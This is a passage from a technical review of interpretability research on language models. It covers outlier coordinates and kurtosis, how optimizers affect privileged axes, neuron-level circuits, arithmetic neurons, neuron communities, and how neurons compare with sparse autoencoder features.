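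He and colleagues measure kurtosis differently, from each coordinate's root mean square over many tokens, so their values range from 1 to d. This version has a useful relationship to rotation. Suppose the stream has d coordinates and we record it for n tokens, scaled so that the average squared entry is 1. Then

n²d · kurtosis + (sum of squared overlaps between different coordinates) = (sum of squared dot products between tokens).

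The overlap between two coordinates is the sum, over all tokens, of the product of their values. Rotations don't affect the right side, so they can only trade kurtosis against overlap. For example, the single vector (1.41, 0) has a kurtosis of 2 and no overlap, so the left side is 4. Rotating it to (1, 1) lowers the kurtosis to 1 and raises the overlap term to 2, which keeps the left side at 4. *Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) argues that Adam is poor at moving activation into the overlap term, so the activation builds up as kurtosis. The paper's experiments are on image compression, so they are only indirect evidence for language models.

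Newer optimisers treat directions more evenly than Adam does. SOAP, for example, scales its steps in a rotated basis, and He and colleagues found that it reduces outliers. Rounding to 8 bits raised perplexity from 14.71 to 14.87 in a 125-million-parameter model trained with SOAP and without normalisation layers, compared with a rise from 16.00 to 63.4 in a standard model trained with Adam.

According to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), Muon adjusts its steps along the singular directions of each weight matrix's gradient. Those directions rotate with the weights, so Muon's matrix updates should not favour the native axes. However, developers who use Muon for the matrices usually still train embeddings and biases with Adam, so some dependence on the axes can remain.

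There is little direct evidence on Muon. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared activation kurtosis after fine-tuning with Muon and with Adam on eight tasks. Kurtosis was lower with Muon on four tasks, slightly lower with Adam on two, and effectively tied on the other two. These results are weak evidence about pretraining, because fine-tuning starts from weights that an earlier optimiser produced. A much better test would compare the stream's kurtosis in two language models that differ only in which of the two optimisers was used for pretraining.

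### What the outlier coordinates do

Kaul and colleagues suspected that outlier coordinates are an artefact of the optimiser and don't correspond to any meaningful feature of the input, because the same coordinates are large on every text. But a coordinate that barely varies can still affect the output, much like a bias.

Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, studied the last layer of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They ranked all activation values from 50,000 passages by size and called a coordinate an outlier if its median value fell in the top 1%. Each model had 4 to 38 outliers among several thousand coordinates. They then set these outliers to zero and measured how often the model still predicted the next token correctly.

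| Model | Outlier coordinates | Accuracy before | Accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% |
| StableLM 12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% |
| OPT 13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% |

Removing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. In the first five models, the outliers raise the logits of common tokens. When Macocco and colleagues kept only Pythia's 36 outliers and zeroed the other coordinates, the model predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages. The outliers add roughly the same amount to the logit of "the" even when another word fits better. When the model correctly predicts a rarer word, such as "States", the other 5,084 coordinates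 together outweigh the outliers.

This gives the outliers a clear function, but the function belongs to the group as a whole and doesn't give each coordinate a separate meaning. The control has the same weakness as the one Jin and colleagues used for massive values. A fairer comparison would remove equally large directions that don't coincide with the axes.

In two of the other three models, OPT and Gemma, the outliers add almost nothing to the logits of the tokens they favour. In the third, StableLM, removing the outliers does a lot of damage, but they don't favour any particular common token. OPT and Gemma are also the only two of the eight models that use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, though Macocco and colleagues don't test whether this matters. Because the role of outlier coordinates varies between models, it has to be checked in each one.

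These outliers also differ from massive activations, which are larger but occur only on particular tokens, mostly in the middle layers. Both raise kurtosis, so a high value alone doesn't show which kind a model has.

### Coordinates that recur in other models

Kurtosis can reveal a few extreme coordinates but gives little information about the rest. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested all of them by checking whether a model's native axes match something outside the model better than rotated axes do. They studied 12 models from the GPT-2, Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Pythia and Mamba families, ranging from 124 million to 3 billion parameters. Mamba is not a transformer, but it also has a residual stream.

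De Varda and colleagues use a matching method that Khosla and colleagues developed for vision and hearing. To compare two models, it pairs each coordinate of one with the single coordinate of the other whose activations correlate with it most strongly, positively or negatively, on a training set of sentences. It then averages the correlations of the matched pairs on held-out sentences. The result depends on the orientation of the axes but not on their order. De Varda and colleagues repeated the procedure with ten random rotations and with partial rotations that turn the axes gradually.

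They used 627 sentences and averaged each coordinate over the tokens in each sentence. They left out the first token, and the last one if it was punctuation or a special token, because in most models these tokens had extremely large activations that inflated the results.

The comparison paired Pythia 160M with each of the 11 other models and with a second Pythia 160M trained from a different seed. The average correlation was 0.27 on the native axes and 0.25 after a full random rotation. The difference averaged 0.021, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.016 to 0.027, and was positive in all 12 pairs. The two Pythia models matched best, at 0.30, but rotation lowered their correlation about as much as it did for the other pairs. Sharing an architecture therefore made the models more alike without making their axes noticeably more special.

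The researchers then compared the models with human brains, using existing fMRI recordings of people reading the same sentences. They matched each small region of the brain's language network to one model coordinate. Rotation lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 (about 17%) in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 (about 27%) in the other. The correlation fell for every model in both experiments. These percentages sound large mainly because the correlations were small to begin with, which is partly due to noise in the recordings.

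They also matched coordinates with labels that people can name: whether an invented word has the right ending, whether a sentence is grammatical, whether one word names a category that includes another, and how people rate words for sensory and emotional qualities. Native axes scored 0.018 to 0.054 higher than rotated ones on average, and they scored higher in 9 to 12 of the 12 models, depending on the task.

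Finally, de Varda and colleagues trained a rotation to maximize the match and tested it on held-out data, where it did much better than the native axes. It scored 0.78 for grammar, 0.68 for word endings and about 0.6 for the other three sets of labels. The rotation's advantage over the native axes was smaller for the brain data. With all the language regions included, the scores in the first experiment were 0.037 for random axes, 0.044 for native axes and 0.057 for the best rotation, so the native axes were about a third of the way from random to best. They therefore call the native axes partially canonical, meaning better than arbitrary but far from the best available.

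A single rotation fitted to all 23 labels and ratings at once did about as well as separate rotations, which is not very surprising because every model has at least several hundred axes. The trained rotation also uses the labels to choose its axes, while the model's own training never used them. The rotation shows how much information lies along other directions, but a worse match on the native axes is not evidence that they are meaningless.

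### Growth during training

De Varda and colleagues tracked the difference between native and rotated axes during the training of five sizes of Pythia, comparing pairs of models with different seeds. The difference averaged 0.003 before training, indistinguishable from zero, and 0.014 at the end. Most of the increase came after about step 30,000 of 143,000.

Macocco and colleagues found that Pythia 12B already had many last-layer outliers by step 4,000. The models differ in size, but the gap in timing suggests that the appearance of these outliers doesn't fully explain the matching result.

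De Varda and colleagues suggest that Adam may be responsible here too. Adam scales the update to each MLP output weight separately, which could lead a stream coordinate to take most of its input from a few MLP neurons. The coordinate would then respond to the same things as those neurons, and some neurons recur between models. This explanation would link the stream's special axes to the ones the activation function fixes inside the MLP. Nobody has yet tested whether the coordinates that match best are the ones with few strong inputs.

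### How much a small, consistent gap supports

The matching result is good evidence that the stream's coordinates are not completely arbitrary. The difference was positive for all eight targets at each of the four depths the researchers checked, and statistically significant in 28 of the 32 cases. They also standardised each coordinate, because a few coordinates with very large variance would otherwise dominate every rotated axis and make the rotated basis look worse than it is. Standardising prevents this only if it happens before the rotation.

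The result of the second brain experiment is less secure, because the difference becomes marginal under Khosla and colleagues' original method, which matches only positive correlations. De Varda and colleagues attribute this to the late layers of the largest GPT-2 model, where all coordinates share one direction with the same sign.

The effect is consistent across models but small in each of them. A correlation of 0.27 means that the matched coordinate accounts for roughly 7% of the variance, compared with about 6% for a rotated axis. By contrast, when Bau and colleagues rotated a layer of an image network, the number of distinct concept detectors fell by 80%. The average difference of 0.02 in correlation could also come from a minority of coordinates that match well, while the rest match no better than random directions.

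So a search for meaningful directions can reasonably include the native coordinates, and a method that ignores them entirely will miss something. But the gap doesn't justify assigning a meaning to a single coordinate just because its strongest examples look coherent. That would require showing that the coordinate tracks the proposed concept better than the best of an equally large set of rotated axes, on text that wasn't used to choose the coordinate.

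## How well unit-level readings hold up in experiments

Even when the architecture fixes a unit's axis, only experiments can show whether the unit helps explain what the model does. Researchers remove units, keep only a few, or change their strength, then measure the effect on the model's predictions. Most recent experiments concern the MLP's hidden layer, where single units now look more useful than they did in older studies of GPT-2 and Pythia.

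### Circuits made of single neurons

Arora and colleagues measured how many coordinates are needed to account for one behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B, and how this number depends on the space the coordinates come from. A circuit is a set of components that accounts for a behaviour. Llama's MLP is gated, so its hidden coordinates are gated units, although researchers in this area call them neurons.

The behaviour was subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has", and after "The secretary near the cars" it should prefer "has". The score m is the logit of the correct verb minus the logit of the other one. To test a circuit, the researchers replaced every coordinate outside it with that coordinate's average over a dataset, and then calculated

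faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing)),

where m(nothing) is the score with all the coordinates averaged. Completeness is the same fraction with the circuit's own coordinates averaged and all the others kept. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. For example, suppose the full model scores 5 and the model with everything averaged scores 1. A circuit that scores 4.6 by itself has a faithfulness of 0.9, and if the model scores 1.4 without it, its completeness is 0.1.

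There are too many possible circuits to test them all, so Arora and colleagues estimated each coordinate's effect and kept those with the highest estimates. One method, integrated gradients, multiplies the change in a coordinate between a sentence and its counterpart by the average gradient of the score along the path between them. This required ten backward passes and gave noisy results.

The other method, RelP (relevance patching), needs one pass. It treats the normalisation divisor, the attention weights and the sigmoid factor inside SiLU as constants, so the only nonlinear step left is the product inside each gated unit. Multiplying each factor of that product by its gradient and adding the results counts the product twice, so RelP halves the gradient at this step. For example, with a gate input of 2 and a linear value of 3, the activation is 5.28, but the sum is 10.57. These simplifications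 affect only which neurons are chosen, because the final test runs the original model.

Circuits in the hidden layer were about 100 times smaller than those in the MLP's output. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, although the model has 458,752 neurons at each token position. With integrated gradients, the neuron circuits were somewhat larger than circuits built from sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, but RelP closed this gap. Gemma 2 2B and 9B showed a similar pattern with integrated gradients. In the 2B model, neurons stayed competitive even when the SAE had 65,000 directions.

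These circuits cover a single grammatical distinction in four sentence patterns, so 200 neurons is not typical for a behaviour. Even 200 is a lot for a person to read, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that fairly comprehensive circuits have too many neurons to interpret easily.

They also traced the two-step question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" in the chat version of the model. Of 257 neurons with high estimated effects, they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They multiplied each group's activations by a constant, which is called steering. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted the groups' labels. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for instance, the model named the capitals of other states.

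One neuron in layer 23, automatically described as the word "is" in text about state capitals, had a large effect by itself. The researchers varied its activation from zero to twice the original on 50 questions of the same kind. This could change the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". The neuron therefore affects whether the model takes the last step from a state to its capital. The experiment does not show what the neuron does in other text.

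### Whether the privileged basis explains the gap

Arora and colleagues hypothesize that the hidden layer gives smaller circuits because its axes, unlike the output's, are privileged. Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of privileged axes, because the two spaces also differ in size (14,336 coordinates against 4,096) and in position.

Whether coordinates come before or after the output matrix could alone produce a large gap. A single active neuron changes nearly all 4,096 output coordinates, so preserving its contribution takes one coordinate before the matrix and perhaps thousands after it. The highest estimated effects were also concentrated in the last two layers in the output space, but spread more evenly through the model in the hidden layer. A privileged basis doesn't obviously explain that difference.

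A rotation control would keep the size and position the same. We would rotate the hidden vector at random, estimate the effect of each rotated coordinate, replace all but the highest-ranked ones with their means, and rotate back before applying the output matrix. On either set of axes, keeping every coordinate gives the original model and replacing every coordinate with its mean gives the same fully ablated model, so faithfulness would have the same scale.

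A small example shows what the control could detect. Suppose four neurons have activations (4, 0, 0, 0) and the score's gradient is (1, 0, 0, 0). Multiplying them coordinate by coordinate gives effects of (4, 0, 0, 0), so one neuron accounts for the total effect. A suitable rotation turns the activations into (2, 2, 2, 2) and the gradient into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The effects become (1, 1, 1, 1), which still add up to 4, but a faithful circuit now needs all four coordinates. If rotated circuits in Llama turned out to be much larger than native ones, the neuron axes would be privileged in practice for this behaviour. If they were about the same size, the size and position of the space would explain the result.

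In their study of universal neurons, Gurnee and colleagues ran a related test on the hidden space by mixing GPT-2's ungated neurons at random. They measured whether neurons recur in separately trained models, not how many neurons a behaviour needs.

Even if the hidden layer's native axes clearly outperformed random rotations, other axes might do better. In the residual stream, a trained rotation matched human labels much better than the native coordinates did.

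### Neurons that add numbers

Some of the best evidence that the neuron axes matter comes from research on arithmetic. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What is six months after August?" The model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. It uses the same addition mechanism for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums.

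The researchers first located the mechanism without assuming that neurons were the right units. They used distributed alignment search to find a small subspace of the residual stream that carries the answer. Copying this subspace's contents from one prompt to another should make the model give the first prompt's answer. For addition, the subspace had 16 dimensions. They then measured what fraction of each layer-18 neuron's output vector lies in the subspace. The fraction was above 0.4 for 28 of the layer's 14,336 neurons; for a random direction, it would be about 0.06.

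Setting these 28 neurons to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. When the researchers removed all the other neurons in the layer instead, accuracy fell only to 86%. Most of the new errors came from sums of two large numbers, so the cutoff may have excluded some neurons that handle such sums.

Feucht and colleagues report no rotation control, but the argument from outliers in the weights of gated units also applies here. After a random rotation, every mixture of output vectors would overlap with the subspace by about the average amount, so the 28 outliers are good evidence that the neuron axes are privileged in practice for this computation.

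The same study shows why a privileged axis may still lack a meaning of its own. The 28 neurons fall into groups that respond periodically to the sum, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group writes to its own plane in the residual stream, where the angle represents the sum. For a sum of 22, the angle is 72 degrees in the period-10 plane, the same as for 12 or 32, and 144 degrees in the period-5 plane. The output vectors of several neurons add up to produce each angle, so no single neuron represents the sum.

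The two neurons with period 2 also illustrate the sign problem of gated units. One is active when an even and an odd number give an odd sum, and the other when two even numbers give an even sum. Their output vectors point in almost the same direction, with a cosine of 0.997. But the second neuron's activations are always negative, so the two push the prediction in opposite directions. Someone who read only the output weights would conclude that both neurons have the same effect. Removing the pair moved probability from the correct answer to its neighbours.

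### Groups of neurons found without a chosen task

Both of these studies started from a task the researchers had chosen. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) instead searched ten million text prompts for groups of neurons that Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly uses together.

For each prompt, they estimated each neuron's effect on the model's most likely next token by multiplying the neuron's activation by the gradient of that token's log probability. They kept the five neurons with the largest effects in each layer. They linked two neurons if they appeared on the same prompts much more often than their individual frequencies would predict, and used a standard clustering algorithm to divide the resulting graph into groups of up to 128 neurons. As a check, they ranked layer-18 neurons by the same estimate on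 arithmetic prompts. The top 40 included 17 of the 28 addition neurons for plain sums and 14 of the 15 that Feucht and colleagues had linked to weekdays.

Shilov and colleagues tested the communities on another ten million prompts. They measured changes with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. If the model was certain of one token, a divergence of 0.7 means that the token's probability has dropped to about 50%, and 0.2 means that it has dropped to about 82%. A community explains a set of layers on a prompt if it passes three tests:

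- Removing the community from these layers changes the prediction by at least 0.7.
- Removing all the neurons in these layers also changes it by at least 0.7.
- Removing all the neurons except the community changes it by at most 0.2.

In the last two tests, the researchers kept a few "always on" neurons, which rank among the most influential on more than 20% of prompts.

One community of six neurons makes the model choose a word that begins with a vowel after "an". Each neuron is in a different layer between layers 2 and 14. The experiment used 8,000 random prompts that ended in "an".

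| Change in the six layers | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Remove the six neurons | 4.99 |
| Remove all neurons except four always-on ones | 3.15 |
| Keep only the six neurons and the four always-on ones | 0.053 |

Removing six random neurons had almost no effect on most prompts, but removing the six selected neurons changed the model's top prediction after "Diagnostic services play an" from "essential" to "crucial". The six layers contain 86,016 neurons, so a tiny fraction of them accounts for nearly all of the layers' effect on these prompts. Removing only the six selected neurons does more damage than removing almost all the neurons, which suggests that the others make words that don't fit after "an" more likely.

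Of the test prompts, 10.3% had at least one layer that a single community explained, 8.7% had at least four such layers, and 3.3% had at least twelve. These explanations are partial, because the attention heads and all other MLP layers kept working normally during the tests.

Part of the coverage doesn't depend on finding the right groups. In a smaller run, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between communities within each layer, and the shuffled communities still covered 2.9% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real ones. A shuffled community can probably pass when it contains one neuron that produces most of an effect. The shuffled communities still consist of native neurons, so this control tests the grouping but not the choice of axes.

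Some of the remaining 90% of prompts may depend on computations that involve many neurons at once, which would make single neurons poor units for explaining them. But the method could also have missed small groups. It covers only the last token position, assigns each neuron to one group at a time, and needs enough examples of a behaviour to detect it. Also, if several layers can do the same job, removing one of them may change the prediction by less than 0.7, in which case the prompt isn't counted even if few neurons are involved. Small groups of neurons may therefore explain more than 10.3% of prompts, but these results don't show that they do.

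The behaviours Shilov and colleagues found are also mostly simple. A language model sorted 5,281 communities by function, classing 42% as completing common phrases and 20% as suppressing particular words. Retrieval and computation made up 4% of communities and 3% of the explained prompts. The researchers warn that these labels may be inaccurate or too broad, but the results suggest that small groups of neurons most often handle frequent, local choices between words.

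### Neurons or learned features

The main alternative to neurons is a learned dictionary, such as an SAE. A transcoder is a similar model trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input using rarely active hidden units, which replace the neurons in the computation. In a cross-layer transcoder, each unit can also write to later layers.

A dictionary can separate features in superposition, which a rotation of the neuron axes can't do. In the one-layer model studied in *Towards Monosemanticity*, dictionary directions were far easier to interpret than neurons. Dictionaries can also find concepts that nobody thought to look for.

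In the Dallas example, Arora and colleagues found six groups of neurons that match the categories from earlier work, in which Anthropic researchers traced the same kind of question in another model using cross-layer transcoders. Arora and colleagues call the match striking. It is encouraging, but they chose 23 of 257 neurons by hand with the earlier categories available, so it doesn't show that someone who started from the neurons alone would have reached the same account.

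Arora and colleagues object to dictionaries mainly because of reconstruction error. The learned directions never add up exactly to the original activation, which leaves part of the model's computation in an unexplained remainder. In their comparison, an SAE circuit could include this remainder as a separate component that nobody can interpret, while a circuit of neurons has no such component. They also point out that dictionaries can split one concept over several directions, and that researchers who want to follow a model through training have to train new dictionaries or use extra computation.

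Neuron activations add up exactly to the original activation, with no remainder, which makes neurons a more accurate starting point. This doesn't make them more meaningful, because the coordinates of a randomly rotated hidden space also add up exactly. The case for neurons is that they combine this exactness with small circuits. A closer comparison would make that case more convincing, because the SAEs that Arora and colleagues used were trained on MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream, not on the hidden layer where the neurons are. Equal circuit sizes also don't show that a typical neuron in the circuit is as easy to understand as a typical SAE feature.

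Other researchers dispute the premise that neurons are badly mixed. According to Shilov and colleagues, Nick Cammarata proposed in 2026 that much apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons generalising across related patterns. One of the addition neurons fits this idea, responding to seven hours after 06:00, seven months after June, and seventeen hours after 16:00. Its strongest examples could look like an unrelated mixture of times and months, but one rule about final digits covers them all. The rule was easier to recognise because the researchers already knew that the neuron took part in addition, and this example doesn't show how many other polysemantic neurons follow a hidden rule.

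Shilov and colleagues also cite work on a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, by Tigges and colleagues, who report that few neurons are involved in a given computation and that short descriptions of neurons can predict when they are strongly active. Goodfire, an interpretability company, published or co-wrote this work, as well as Cammarata's essay and the studies of addition and communities, so tests by other groups would be valuable.

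Studying subspaces and studying individual neurons can support each other. Feucht and colleagues first learned a subspace, used it to find their 28 neurons, and then used those neurons to work out how the model computes what the subspace contains.

### Three uses of a unit

Part of the disagreement comes from conflating three kinds of claims about a unit, each of which needs different evidence. A researcher can describe when the unit is active, claim that it affects the output, or equate it with a concept.

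To describe when a unit is active, we need a defined set of texts and a comparison with the unit's ordinary behaviour. The examples that activate it most strongly are not enough, and for a gated unit the description has to cover both positive and negative activations. This doesn't require a privileged basis, since we can describe the activity of any direction. Automatic descriptions can miss what a neuron responds to even when the neuron is easy to understand. For a layer-17 neuron in one agreement circuit, the automatic description of its positive activations was about words for qualities or categories. When Arora and colleagues looked at the examples, they found plural nouns in several languages.

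In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) measured how all 147,456 neurons of OpenCoder-1.5B, a small programming model, respond to elements of the Python language. For the "for" loop, one set of prompts contained real loops, and another contained the word "for" in other roles, such as in a comment or a string. Wilam divided each neuron's activations by their normal spread at similar positions, then subtracted the average for the second set from the average for the first. The loop's carriers are the 5% of neurons with the largest results.

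When Wilam generated the prompts a second time from the same rules, the two sets of carriers for the "for" loop overlapped by 87%, compared with 5% by chance. But the result depended on choices that neuron studies often leave unstated. Using a coarser definition of normal behaviour changed which neurons counted as carriers, and the old and new sets typically overlapped by 73% to 87%. Changing the mix of surrounding code typically moved a construct's profile more than twice as far as generating new prompts did. A statement such as "this neuron responds to loops" is therefore incomplete without the kind of text and the baseline.

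Showing that a neuron affects the model's output requires an intervention, because a neuron can track something the model never uses. The effect must also exceed that of a fair control. Wilam set each construct's carrier neurons to zero, then did the same to an equal number of random neurons. At the end of the main training run, removing the carriers raised the loss at positions where Python's grammar fixes the next token by 0.40 more than removing random neurons did (median across 16 constructs). The random neurons may be less active than the carriers, so controls with similar activity would make the comparison stronger.

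Removing neurons one at a time can badly underestimate their roles. In the "an" community of six neurons, removing any single neuron left the average divergence between 0.06 and 0.07, about the same as with all six present. But with the other five absent, the layer-14 neuron alone reduced the divergence from 4.56 to 0.68. Removing the layer-14 and layer-5 neurons together raised the divergence to 0.65, and removing the layer-12 neuron as well raised it to 2.20. Shilov and colleagues compare this to redundant voting. Other communities have much less redundancy. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

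Researchers also know a unit's effect only on the texts they tested. The layer-23 neuron from the Dallas example changes answers about state capitals, but it could do something else in a recipe or a computer program.

Equating a unit with a concept requires the most evidence. The unit must respond to the concept wherever it occurs and to little else, and its effect must fit the concept. It must also do better than other candidates, including rotated axes, learned directions and groups of neurons. A privileged axis makes the choice of unit non-arbitrary, but it doesn't guarantee that the unit meets any of these requirements.

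Wilam's results show that ordinary neurons can fall far short of this standard. A "for" loop and the "for" inside a list comprehension, a compact way of building a list, share only about a quarter of the neurons that carry them. An indented loop and an unindented one, which do the same thing but begin with different tokens, share about half. So neither the word nor its role determines which neurons carry a construct. These neurons also tend to be ones that carry many other Python constructs, and Wilam explicitly does not claim that neurons are concepts.

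The "an" community comes closer, but only as a group. Of the 20,339 test prompts on which the full community passed all three tests, 99.7% ended in the article "an", and on most random prompts with that ending, the six neurons were enough to preserve the prediction. These results show where the group affects the prediction, but its neurons may also respond to other text without much effect on the next token. Because several combinations of the six can replace one another, "the model's rule for 'an'" describes the group better than it describes any one neuron.
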